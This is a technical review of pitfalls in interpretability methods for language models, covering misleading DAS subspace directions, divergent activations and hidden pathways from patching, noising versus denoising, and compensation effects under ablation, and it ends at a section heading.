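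The direction is close to the equal mixture the algebra predicts, with a null-space part of length 0.65 and a row-space part of length 0.75. If the later layers respond roughly in proportion to the change they receive, these numbers imply that about five-sixths of the difference between the prompts along this direction came from the null-space part. The row-space part is nearly dormant.

The residual-stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect in a similar test. The residual stream has no true null space, because every direction in it affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that the three main Name Mover heads ignore when they compute their attention weights. Removing the part of the residual-stream direction that lies along these ignored directions only reduced the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%.

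They had other evidence for this direction. Without using DAS, they calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the Name Mover heads' attention from one name to the other. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, and the direction's cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Among the heads and MLPs in layers 5 to 8, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders. The layer 8 MLP does not normally write name position there, but patching its illusory direction makes it do so.

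Giving DAS more dimensions didn't solve the problem. With 100 directions in the MLP, the decrease rose to 62%, but it fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched those as separate directions. The same treatment barely changed the residual-stream result, at 200% compared with 190%.

#### An MLP with random weights

In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights. This MLP received the same residual stream as the layer 8 MLP and was scaled so that its outputs were about as large. To avoid breaking the model, they kept the real MLP in place and added only the difference that the patch made to the random MLP's output. Patching the direction that DAS found reduced the logit difference even more than patching the one in the real MLP.

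A random MLP can't have learned to represent name position or pass it on, so the patch succeeds because of where the layer is in the network, regardless of what the layer computes.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes information along a direction r in the stream and a later component reads it there. A misleading direction in an MLP between them requires two directions in the hidden activations. The first is one that W_out converts into r. GPT-2 small always has one because its W_out matrices have full rank, so they can produce any direction in the stream. The second is a direction in the null space of W_out along which the hidden activations vary with the information. Such a direction is likely to exist because the MLP receives the whole stream, including the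 part along r.

The MLP's nonlinear function could in principle destroy that information, but most of it seems to survive. Makelov and colleagues picked random directions in the stream and used linear regression to predict the stream's value along them from the hidden activations. The regression explained 71% of the variance on average. In another test, they added or subtracted a random vector 1% as long as the stream's own vector, and a linear classifier identified the change correctly 87% of the time. The argument is informal, and they demonstrated the effect itself on only two tasks.

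### Changing a fact where it is not stored

For the other task, factual recall, Makelov and colleagues used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL can recall, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome". For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the landmark's name. Patching from the Colosseum prompt along this direction should make the model output "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's location.

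Patching the directions changed the model's answers, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part. Patching the whole MLP hardly changed the logit difference. The difference between the two landmarks' activations also lay mostly along the null-space part (cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the row-space part).

This may explain a puzzle about editing facts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a fact by altering the output matrix of one MLP layer:

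W_out′ = W_out + a bᵀ.

The edited layer adds (b · h) a to its usual output for every hidden activation h. Let k be the activation that represents the Eiffel Tower, and let t be an output that would make the model answer "Rome". ROME sets a = t − W_out k and requires b · k = 1, so the edited layer outputs exactly t when it receives k. Many vectors b satisfy this requirement, and ROME chooses the one that changes the layer's other outputs least.

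Meng and colleagues had also used a form of activation patching to locate the layers that store a fact. According to Makelov and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that editing can work even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored, although one would expect edits to work only in the layers that patching had identified.

A misleading patch and a ROME-style edit turn out to be nearly the same thing. Patching along v changes the MLP's output by

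((h_source − h_dest) · v) W_out v.

If a equals this vector, then for any b with b · h_dest = 1, the edited layer gives the same output at that token as the patched one. So wherever a direction of this kind exists, there is also an edit with the same effect, whether or not the layer stores the fact. The edit applies at every token and the patch at only one, but Makelov and colleagues compared the two and found a negligible difference.

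They also tried to reproduce edits with patches, but an exact match isn't feasible in practice because v must have length 1, which limits the patch's strength. They therefore allowed other lengths and moved the activation's value along v towards zero instead of copying it from a source prompt. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely approximated ROME's edits. It relied heavily on the null-space part, without which it produced less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

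The edit itself involves no illusion, since it is meant to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed one way an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which fits what Hase and colleagues observed. Makelov's group judged each edit by whether the model gave the new answer and by how much the edit disturbed the layer's outputs, but didn't check whether the model also updated related facts.

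### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that these directions exist and are probably common, but argue that the test for them is unsound, the geometry behind them is ordinary and the experiments are weak.

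#### Does the test reject good directions?

The test compares patching along a direction with patching along only its row-space component. If most of the effect vanishes with the second patch, the direction is suspect. Wu and colleagues applied the test to unit 3 of the toy network, the direction everyone accepts.

The null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1) is a plane that contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2). Unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), which isn't perpendicular to that plane, so it splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the row-space part gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch. This is 20% of the full patch's effect, so the accepted direction seems to fail the test.

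However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. A shorter vector moves the activation only part of the way to the source's value. The fraction is the length squared, here 0.2, which accounts for the whole loss.

Scaling the row-space part to length 1 gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the dot product of this difference with the scaled direction is 4/√5. The patch therefore adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), which makes the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is then 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so this patch restores the full effect.

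Normalising also corrects the mixed direction. Its row-space part is (0, 0.57, 0.28), another multiple of (0, 2, 1), so scaling it to length 1 gives the same vector.

| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, not normalised | Row-space part, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2, mixed equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without normalisation, the bad direction does better on the test than the good one, and with normalisation both pass. Wu and colleagues add in a footnote that the original code normalises the two parts and that this makes the discrepancy larger, but for the row-space patch it makes the discrepancy smaller. Their example therefore doesn't show that the test, applied properly, rejects a good direction. They are right, though, that the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in the network meant to illustrate the problem.

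This is unavoidable in the toy network because it has only one output. Its row space is a single line, so every direction that affects the output has the same normalised row-space part. In GPT-2 small, the row space of an MLP's output matrix has 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

Even there, a bad result is hard to interpret. Let v_n and v_r be the null-space and row-space parts of v, and let d be the difference between the source and destination activations. As Wu and colleagues work out, the patch changes the layer's output by

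(d · v_n + d · v_r) W_out v_r.

Adding a null-space component to a direction can strengthen a patch whenever the prompts differ along that component, even in an MLP that the model uses for the task. DAS would then include such a component in the direction it finds, and removing it would weaken the patch. The size of the remaining effect should distinguish this case from one where the model doesn't use the MLP. Makelov and colleagues don't establish how large an effect to expect from a good direction in an MLP, because the directions that passed their test were all in the residual stream.

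#### Is variation in the null space suspicious?

Wu and colleagues also argue that it is normal for activations to vary in the null space. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible activations. In the toy network, these lie on the line through (1, 0, 1). The layers before the hidden units determine that line, and the layers after them determine the null space. The line and the null space need not be perpendicular, so inputs will generally cause some variation that does not affect later layers.

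The null space makes up three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2 small's MLPs, so a random direction would have a null-space part of length about 0.87. The suspect MLP direction's null-space part was shorter, at 0.65, which counts against treating a large null-space part as evidence of a problem.

The complaint is also that the patch gives variation in the null space an effect it doesn't have in an ordinary run, by linking it to something else. A patch along one direction may also produce activations that no input can produce, although Wu and colleagues write that patches stay within the set that inputs can produce. For example, (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) both lie off the line.

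Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence that the row-space part was dormant. Some of that evidence came from plots of the activations, in which the two name orders separated more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part. They point out that a correlation between activations and a concept doesn't establish what the activations do. Huang and colleagues had found neurons whose activations tracked a concept but had little effect on the output. This is a fair objection to the plots, but patching each part separately gave causal evidence for the same claim.

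#### Was 4.2% a failed search?

The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, on a task where GPT-2 small's accuracy is about 92%. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything. In earlier work on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model, they had found directions with an IIA of around 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. When they ran the IOI task themselves, they got 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, close to the original results. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. According to Makelov and colleagues, the MLP's hidden activations do carry that information, but mostly along null-space directions, so little of it reaches the layer's output.

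One objection to measuring the fractional decrease in logit difference is that a large percentage can hide a trivial change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves even though the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 small starts out far more confident than this, and a fall in the odds from 27:1 to 6:1 isn't trivial.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so one component can matter even if it can't flip the answer alone. The reply from Wu and colleagues contains evidence for this. When they trained DAS on single heads in layer 8, every head had an IIA of 0%, including the two S-Inhibition heads. Those two together stayed below 20%, while the whole attention block reached 48%. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the heads carry the signal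 jointly. If a head with an IIA of 0% can be part of the circuit, then a low IIA can't show that a component is irrelevant, and the case against the MLP needs other evidence.

Still, the low IIA makes this example less worrying for users of DAS. Someone who followed the usual practice of reporting IIA would have seen 4.2% and probably would not have claimed to have found where the model represents name position.

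Wu and colleagues also objected to the fact-recall experiment, even though its directions did flip answers. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't work for other facts. The hypothesis was also nearly trivial, because the proposed algorithm simply returns the answer to the source prompt. We should expect DAS to find a direction that fits this for a single pair.

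### The version with Geiger as co-author

Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, signed the reply and also co-authored the version that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024. They had already thanked him in the 2023 version for help with the writing and for pushing back on the framing. The 2024 version keeps the term "interpretability illusion" and the same IOI results.

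The later version makes somewhat narrower claims. Its abstract attributes the effect to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions, and its introduction adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The earlier version had examined overfitting by training on sentences with only two names. The resulting directions worked much better on the training sentences than on new ones, but DAS still didn't find strong directions in layers far from layer 8.

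The ICLR version also moves the toy network to an appendix and changes one weight from 2 to −2. It keeps the proof that every patch has a matching edit, but omits the work on approximating edits with patches and the long discussion of why the phenomenon deserves to be called an illusion. Neither the reply nor the objections in it appear. The practical advice in both versions is to run DAS on the residual stream, where no information at that token can bypass the patch, and to look for evidence beyond the effect on the output.

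### What depends on the word "illusion"

Calculation can't settle some of the disagreement. The toy network's hidden state (x, 0, x) is the sum of a part along the mixed direction, (x/2, x/2, 0), and a remainder, (x/2, −x/2, x). The first part contributes x to the output, and the remainder contributes −x + x = 0. So we can say either that unit 3 carries the input or that the mixed direction carries it and everything else cancels out, because both descriptions fit the same numbers.

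Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. If we rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that the mixed direction becomes one of them, that direction takes over unit 3's role. Of the other two axes, one is then a disconnected direction and the other is a dormant direction. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and accept both descriptions as correct.

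The results for GPT-2 small similarly allow two explanations. Either the layer 8 MLP plays no real part in the IOI task, or it contains directions that carry name position but whose effects cancel. Both explanations fit the −8% from patching the whole MLP and the 46.7% from patching the single direction. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first, simpler explanation because it would be strange for every MLP between two communicating components to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also assume that heads and MLPs are natural units. The rotation that would make the MLP direction look ordinary has to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's, and someone who doesn't share that assumption has less reason to object to the mixing.

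The same cancelling directions exist in the random MLP, so the model didn't learn them in order to do the task. This makes the simpler account more convincing. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the random MLP experiment.

Whether the direction is an illusion then depends on what one wants to explain. Patching it does control the model, which shows something true about how GPT-2 small responds to interventions. But the claim that the layer 8 MLP passes the position of the repeated name to the Name Mover heads would be an unfaithful explanation of how the unmodified model predicts a name.

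It is also still unknown whether a misleading direction can both flip most answers and work on new examples, which matters more for the reliability of DAS than the choice of word does. Neither experiment produced such a direction. The IOI direction worked on new sentences but rarely flipped the answer, while the fact-recall directions flipped answers for the pairs DAS had trained them on. A careful user of DAS would find it much harder to recognise a direction that did both as misleading.

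## Interventions that push activations outside their normal range

As in the toy network with three hidden units, a patch can create a hidden state that no input can produce. The network's response to that state may tell us little about how it handles ordinary inputs.

### Mixing two valid activations

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and real inputs only produce activations within a distance of 1 from the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). If we run the second input but set the first neuron to its value from the first input, the activations become (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Each neuron has a normal value, but no real input produces the two values together.

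Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a version of this example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They prove that, in general, patches that copy individual coordinates are certain to stay within the natural set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. A convex set with this property is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If two neurons are correlated, some combinations of their values are missing, so some patches will leave the natural set, although any particular patch may not.

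Grant and colleagues call a patched activation *divergent* if no input of the intended class produces it. For example, when a patch is meant to make the model treat a singular noun as plural, the patched activation is divergent if no plural noun produces it.

Nobody knows the exact set of natural activations in a real model, so Grant and colleagues compared samples of natural and altered activations using the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one sample would have to move to match the other. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the difference between two classes' average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a variant of DAS. With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant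 and colleagues say this doesn't make conclusions drawn with these methods wrong. They also note that some experiments go much further, multiplying feature values by up to 15.

### When divergence is harmful

Divergence from normal activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, for example because it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. A later layer may also respond only to whether a value is positive. Replacing a 2 with a 5 would then not affect that layer, even if the resulting combination of activations never occurs naturally.

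Harmful divergence can activate a *hidden pathway*, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after a patch. The misleading MLP directions that Makelov and colleagues found are one example. Grant and colleagues construct another with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

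unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network classifies an input as class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B activation should turn it into class A.

| Activation | Source | Units 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Class A | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
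| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Class A | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Class B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Class B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | First class B activation, patched | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | Second class B activation, patched | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | Average of class A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both patches produce the expected answer. But the first one works only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation.

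To check this, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. This moves it to the class average, and the network stops outputting "class A". They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original effect. But the class average isn't a natural activation either, even though it is the midpoint of two natural activations that the network classifies as class A. Averaging natural activations can therefore produce an unnatural one, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

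A patch can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which affects the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that comes from elsewhere. With natural activations, the network answers "class C" only if the context value exceeds 1.25. After the first patch in the table, this threshold falls to 0.75. The patch would therefore appear to work perfectly in tests that used only context values below 0.75.

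### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

To the usual DAS training objective, Grant and colleagues add a *counterfactual latent loss*, which pulls the patched activation h towards a target t. The target is typically an average of natural activations from inputs on which the hypothesised variables have the values that the patch should produce:

loss = ½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t).

When they gave this term a small weight in a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the earth mover's distance fell and IIA stayed about as high. They also trained a small classifier on artificial activations from ten classes. Training a patch with only a version of the new loss gave a distance of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had an IIA above 99%. The directions found with the new loss also worked better on classes with a different spacing.

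That last benefit has been observed only in the artificial setting. The loss also reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The targets also depend on the hypothesis, because the hypothesised variables determine which natural activations the researcher averages.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the natural activations and moves from one activation to another along that surface, rather than along a straight line between them.

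### Detecting hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence. Testing a detector is hard because nobody knows which patches in a real model work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this problem by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each added unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

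where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is always zero on those prompts and the model behaves as before. A patch that pushes x further along u switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the model towards one of the answers.

The benchmark's two tasks are choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun and choosing "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran every patch both with the added pathways on and with them off. A patch counted as a *wrong-mechanism success* if it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on.

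In three of the four pathway types, the added units either write to the output themselves or drive existing neurons, possibly beyond their usual range. The fourth type spreads the effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only their combination is abnormal.

The table shows the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine success. Chance is 0.5, and the ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

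| Detector | What it measures | First three types | Within-range type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the closest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance relative to the natural spread in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | Effect of adding the divergent part to other natural activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
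| Downstream distance | How unusual the activations in later MLP layers are | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping | How much of the effect disappears when later neurons stay in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | The same, after moving later activations towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

A patched activation's distance from natural activations at the patched layer is a poor guide to whether the patch works through the model's own mechanism. On the "he" or "she" task, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded through the model's own. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift can change the answer through an added pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger shift.

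Detectors based on distance also raise many false alarms. In a small artificial network, with each detector set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, nearest neighbour flagged 95% of the cases of harmless divergence in the null space, local PCA flagged 93% and Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly 100%. Grant and colleagues' algorithm flagged 4%, and clamping flagged none because it can't detect a change that has no effect on later layers.

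Clamping records each later MLP neuron's range in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range. Liu and Chen say its high scores on the first three types are partly built in, because holding neurons in range nearly switches off the added pathway. The within-range type is a fairer test, and on Qwen2.5-7B's "he" or "she" task no detector was reliably better than chance.

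*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, already flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance. It classes a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is small and harmful if its effect is large. But patching the right component should also have a large effect, and a patch with a small effect can still cause a dormant change. Nadaf calls the tool a partial mitigation.

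### Searches that find the hidden pathway

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the first three types of added pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task went mostly through the added pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activations in later layers cut the share on "he" or "she" from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when DAS couldn't use the directions that carry the model's own signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still used the first three types of pathway.

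This shows what DAS can do when an easy hidden pathway exists. To see whether such pathways matter in practice, Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to unmodified models. With standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS was barred from the main directions of variation. In that case, about 30% of successes on "is" or "are" depended heavily on such neurons (49 of 154 in one setting). These may be natural hidden pathways, but no ground truth exists to confirm it.

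The low figure is reassuring about only one kind of failure. On the models with added pathways, the same test detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three types but no more than 2.6% for the within-range type. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token. It would probably miss the misleading direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, because that patch writes a fairly ordinary name-position signal that later attention heads use.

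### The distance between the two prompts

Patching a whole head avoids mixing coordinates within the head, because its new activation comes from a real run. But the rest of the network is still processing a different prompt, so this combination of activations may not occur on any input.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how this affects the result. When they noise a head, everything else runs on the original prompt, and when they denoise it, everything else runs on the other prompt. They call the difference between these two effects the *interaction*, and they prove that

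|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · c.

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and c is the maximum curvature of the later computation between these states. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the limit grows as the prompts move apart. If they were linear, c would be zero and the distance wouldn't matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads in the IOI circuit from their original to their patched values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

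Noising and denoising can give very different results. For one Name Mover head in GPT-2 small, denoising had an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference, while noising had an effect of 0.29. The rankings of all heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the second prompt had three unrelated names, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

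Using similar prompts therefore makes the two measurements agree, but it can miss part of the circuit. When the names were swapped, none of the four Induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. When three unrelated names were used instead, one of these heads ranked second, because that comparison also removes the repetition they help detect.

### Does every disturbance count against an experiment?

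Every causal experiment disturbs the system it studies, and a disturbance can be informative even if it never occurs naturally. Engineers can learn what a part does by removing it, even if nobody would normally run the machine without it. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher may even want to patch along a null-space direction to confirm that doing so has no effect.

As with the misleading MLP direction, how much divergence from normal activations matters depends on whether the claim is about controlling the model or about how the unmodified model works. Results so far give little reason to distrust ordinary patches on simple tasks. There is more reason to distrust directions found by an optimiser, particularly where the model's own signal is weak.

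### What to report with a patching result

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in the language model Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of theirs. Patching at the next token position moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, though a hidden pathway at the earlier position remains possible. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence, because natural activations from different trials typically had a similarity of at least 0.997.

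Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing patches in different contexts. Together with the later results, this suggests that a researcher should report:

- whether the claim is about controlling the model or about how it works when nobody patches it
- both prompts, the strength of the patch, and the results of noising and denoising
- how far the patched activation is from natural ones, compared with how far natural ones are from each other, including along the patched directions
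- how much of the effect remains when later neurons stay within their natural ranges
- results in contexts that played no part in choosing the patch, and at a control position
- for a direction found by DAS, whether the same search also succeeds where it shouldn't, such as in a layer with random weights.

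## Components that compensate for or cancel one another

Ablating a component can make it look unimportant even when the model relies on it. The ablation removes what the component was adding to the output, but it also changes the residual stream that later components receive. Those components may then write something different, which can make up for the loss.

### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

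Suppose a logit difference is the sum of contributions from four parts of a model. Head A promotes the right answer. Head B also promotes it slightly, and does so more strongly when A is missing. Head C always contributes −0.3 times what A contributes. The rest of the model contributes 1.0.

| | Intact model | A ablated | A ablated, B and C frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
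| C | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit difference | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

A's *direct effect* is the 2.0 that A itself contributes towards the answer. The output falls by 2.0 if the analyst ablates A and freezes the later components at their outputs from the intact model. A's *total effect* is how much the output falls when the later components can respond, which is only 0.6. The difference of 1.4 is compensation, or *self-repair*. B supplies 0.8 of it by promoting the answer more, and C supplies the other 0.6 by opposing the answer less.

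A component's total effect can also be larger than its direct effect. For example, the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit matter mainly because later heads use their output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered compensation while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover heads. Knocking out all three known ones barely lowered the logit difference, so they repeated path patching with those heads knocked out. They named the eight heads with the largest direct effects "Backup Name Movers", a label that describes what these heads do after the knockout. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured the repeated name.

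Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to work with parts missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2 small.

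McGrath's group gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They resampled one layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer promote the answer more strongly. It also made late MLP layers, which normally push the leading answer down, suppress it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP layers.

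Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by resampling individual heads in Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B on ordinary text from the Pile, a large training corpus. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Compensation was common in later layers but rarely complete. It also varied so much between tokens that, for some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the total effect. Sometimes ablating a head improved the model's prediction.

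Rushing and Nanda don't expect partial compensation to cause much trouble for finding circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so compensation shouldn't hide them, although it could lead researchers to misjudge borderline heads. This argument is less reassuring for narrow tasks like IOI, where the Name Mover heads looked almost dispensable.

### How layer normalisation restores part of the output

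Some compensation happens without any component changing what it writes. Before the final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, *layer normalisation* divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything that remains gets amplified. For a head with only this normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

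change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of the expected −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole logit.

The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, S was larger than S′ on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling and on all of them with zero ablation. Across many layers, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda consider this number imprecise, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100%.

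They also traced compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. On more than 40% of tokens in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Like head C, such neurons often oppose the answer in the intact model and oppose it less after the ablation. Different neurons compensate on different prompts, so an analyst can't add a fixed set of them to the circuit.

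### Compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured each source of compensation on the IOI task:

loss at the output = D − R − B − N.

Ablating ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL removed their direct effect on the answer's logit, but changes elsewhere in the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation, which contributed 0.32 logits. The net change in all other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

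A comparison of Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters used ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct effect from each model. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored about 0.12. One reason is that the opposing heads normally subtract 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model recovers less when those heads subtract less.

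On this task, ablation understates a component's effect less in the larger models, though their later heads still respond to the ablation. In another experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, changes in the other attention heads added up to only 0.07 logits, yet freezing the most helpful heads increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. They studied one task and one training run per model size, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

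### When opposed effects cancel

Cancellation is also common in unmodified networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first. The pattern appeared during the training of OLMo 7B, so it is learned. It is absent from GPT-2, so circuit studies of GPT-2 may understate how much layers cancel in other models.

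A circuit can get a perfect score when the components missing from it cancel one another. Suppose three heads, A, B and N, contribute 3, 2 and −2 to the logit difference.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Gap from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and N (full model) | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 2 |
| A and N | 1 | 2 |

The circuit with only A matches the model's output exactly, though it leaves out two heads that each change the output by 2. Adding either head alone makes the score worse, so a search guided by the score could easily stop at A.

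The naive IOI circuit may have scored so well without the Negative and Backup Name Movers because the effects of those two groups cancel, although Wang and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

The completeness criterion doesn't catch the omission in this example either, because it only removes heads that belong to the circuit. Removing A leaves 0 in the circuit and 2 − 2 = 0 in the model. More generally, if the heads' effects simply add up, then

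F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) = F(M) − F(C)

for every set K of heads in the circuit, because both sides equal the combined effect of the heads left out. So the criterion adds information only when heads interact. It exposed the naive IOI circuit because the Backup Name Movers change their behaviour when other heads are missing. To find omitted heads that merely cancel, the analyst has to ablate them separately in the full model. Removing B, for instance, lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1.

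### The cost of checking completeness

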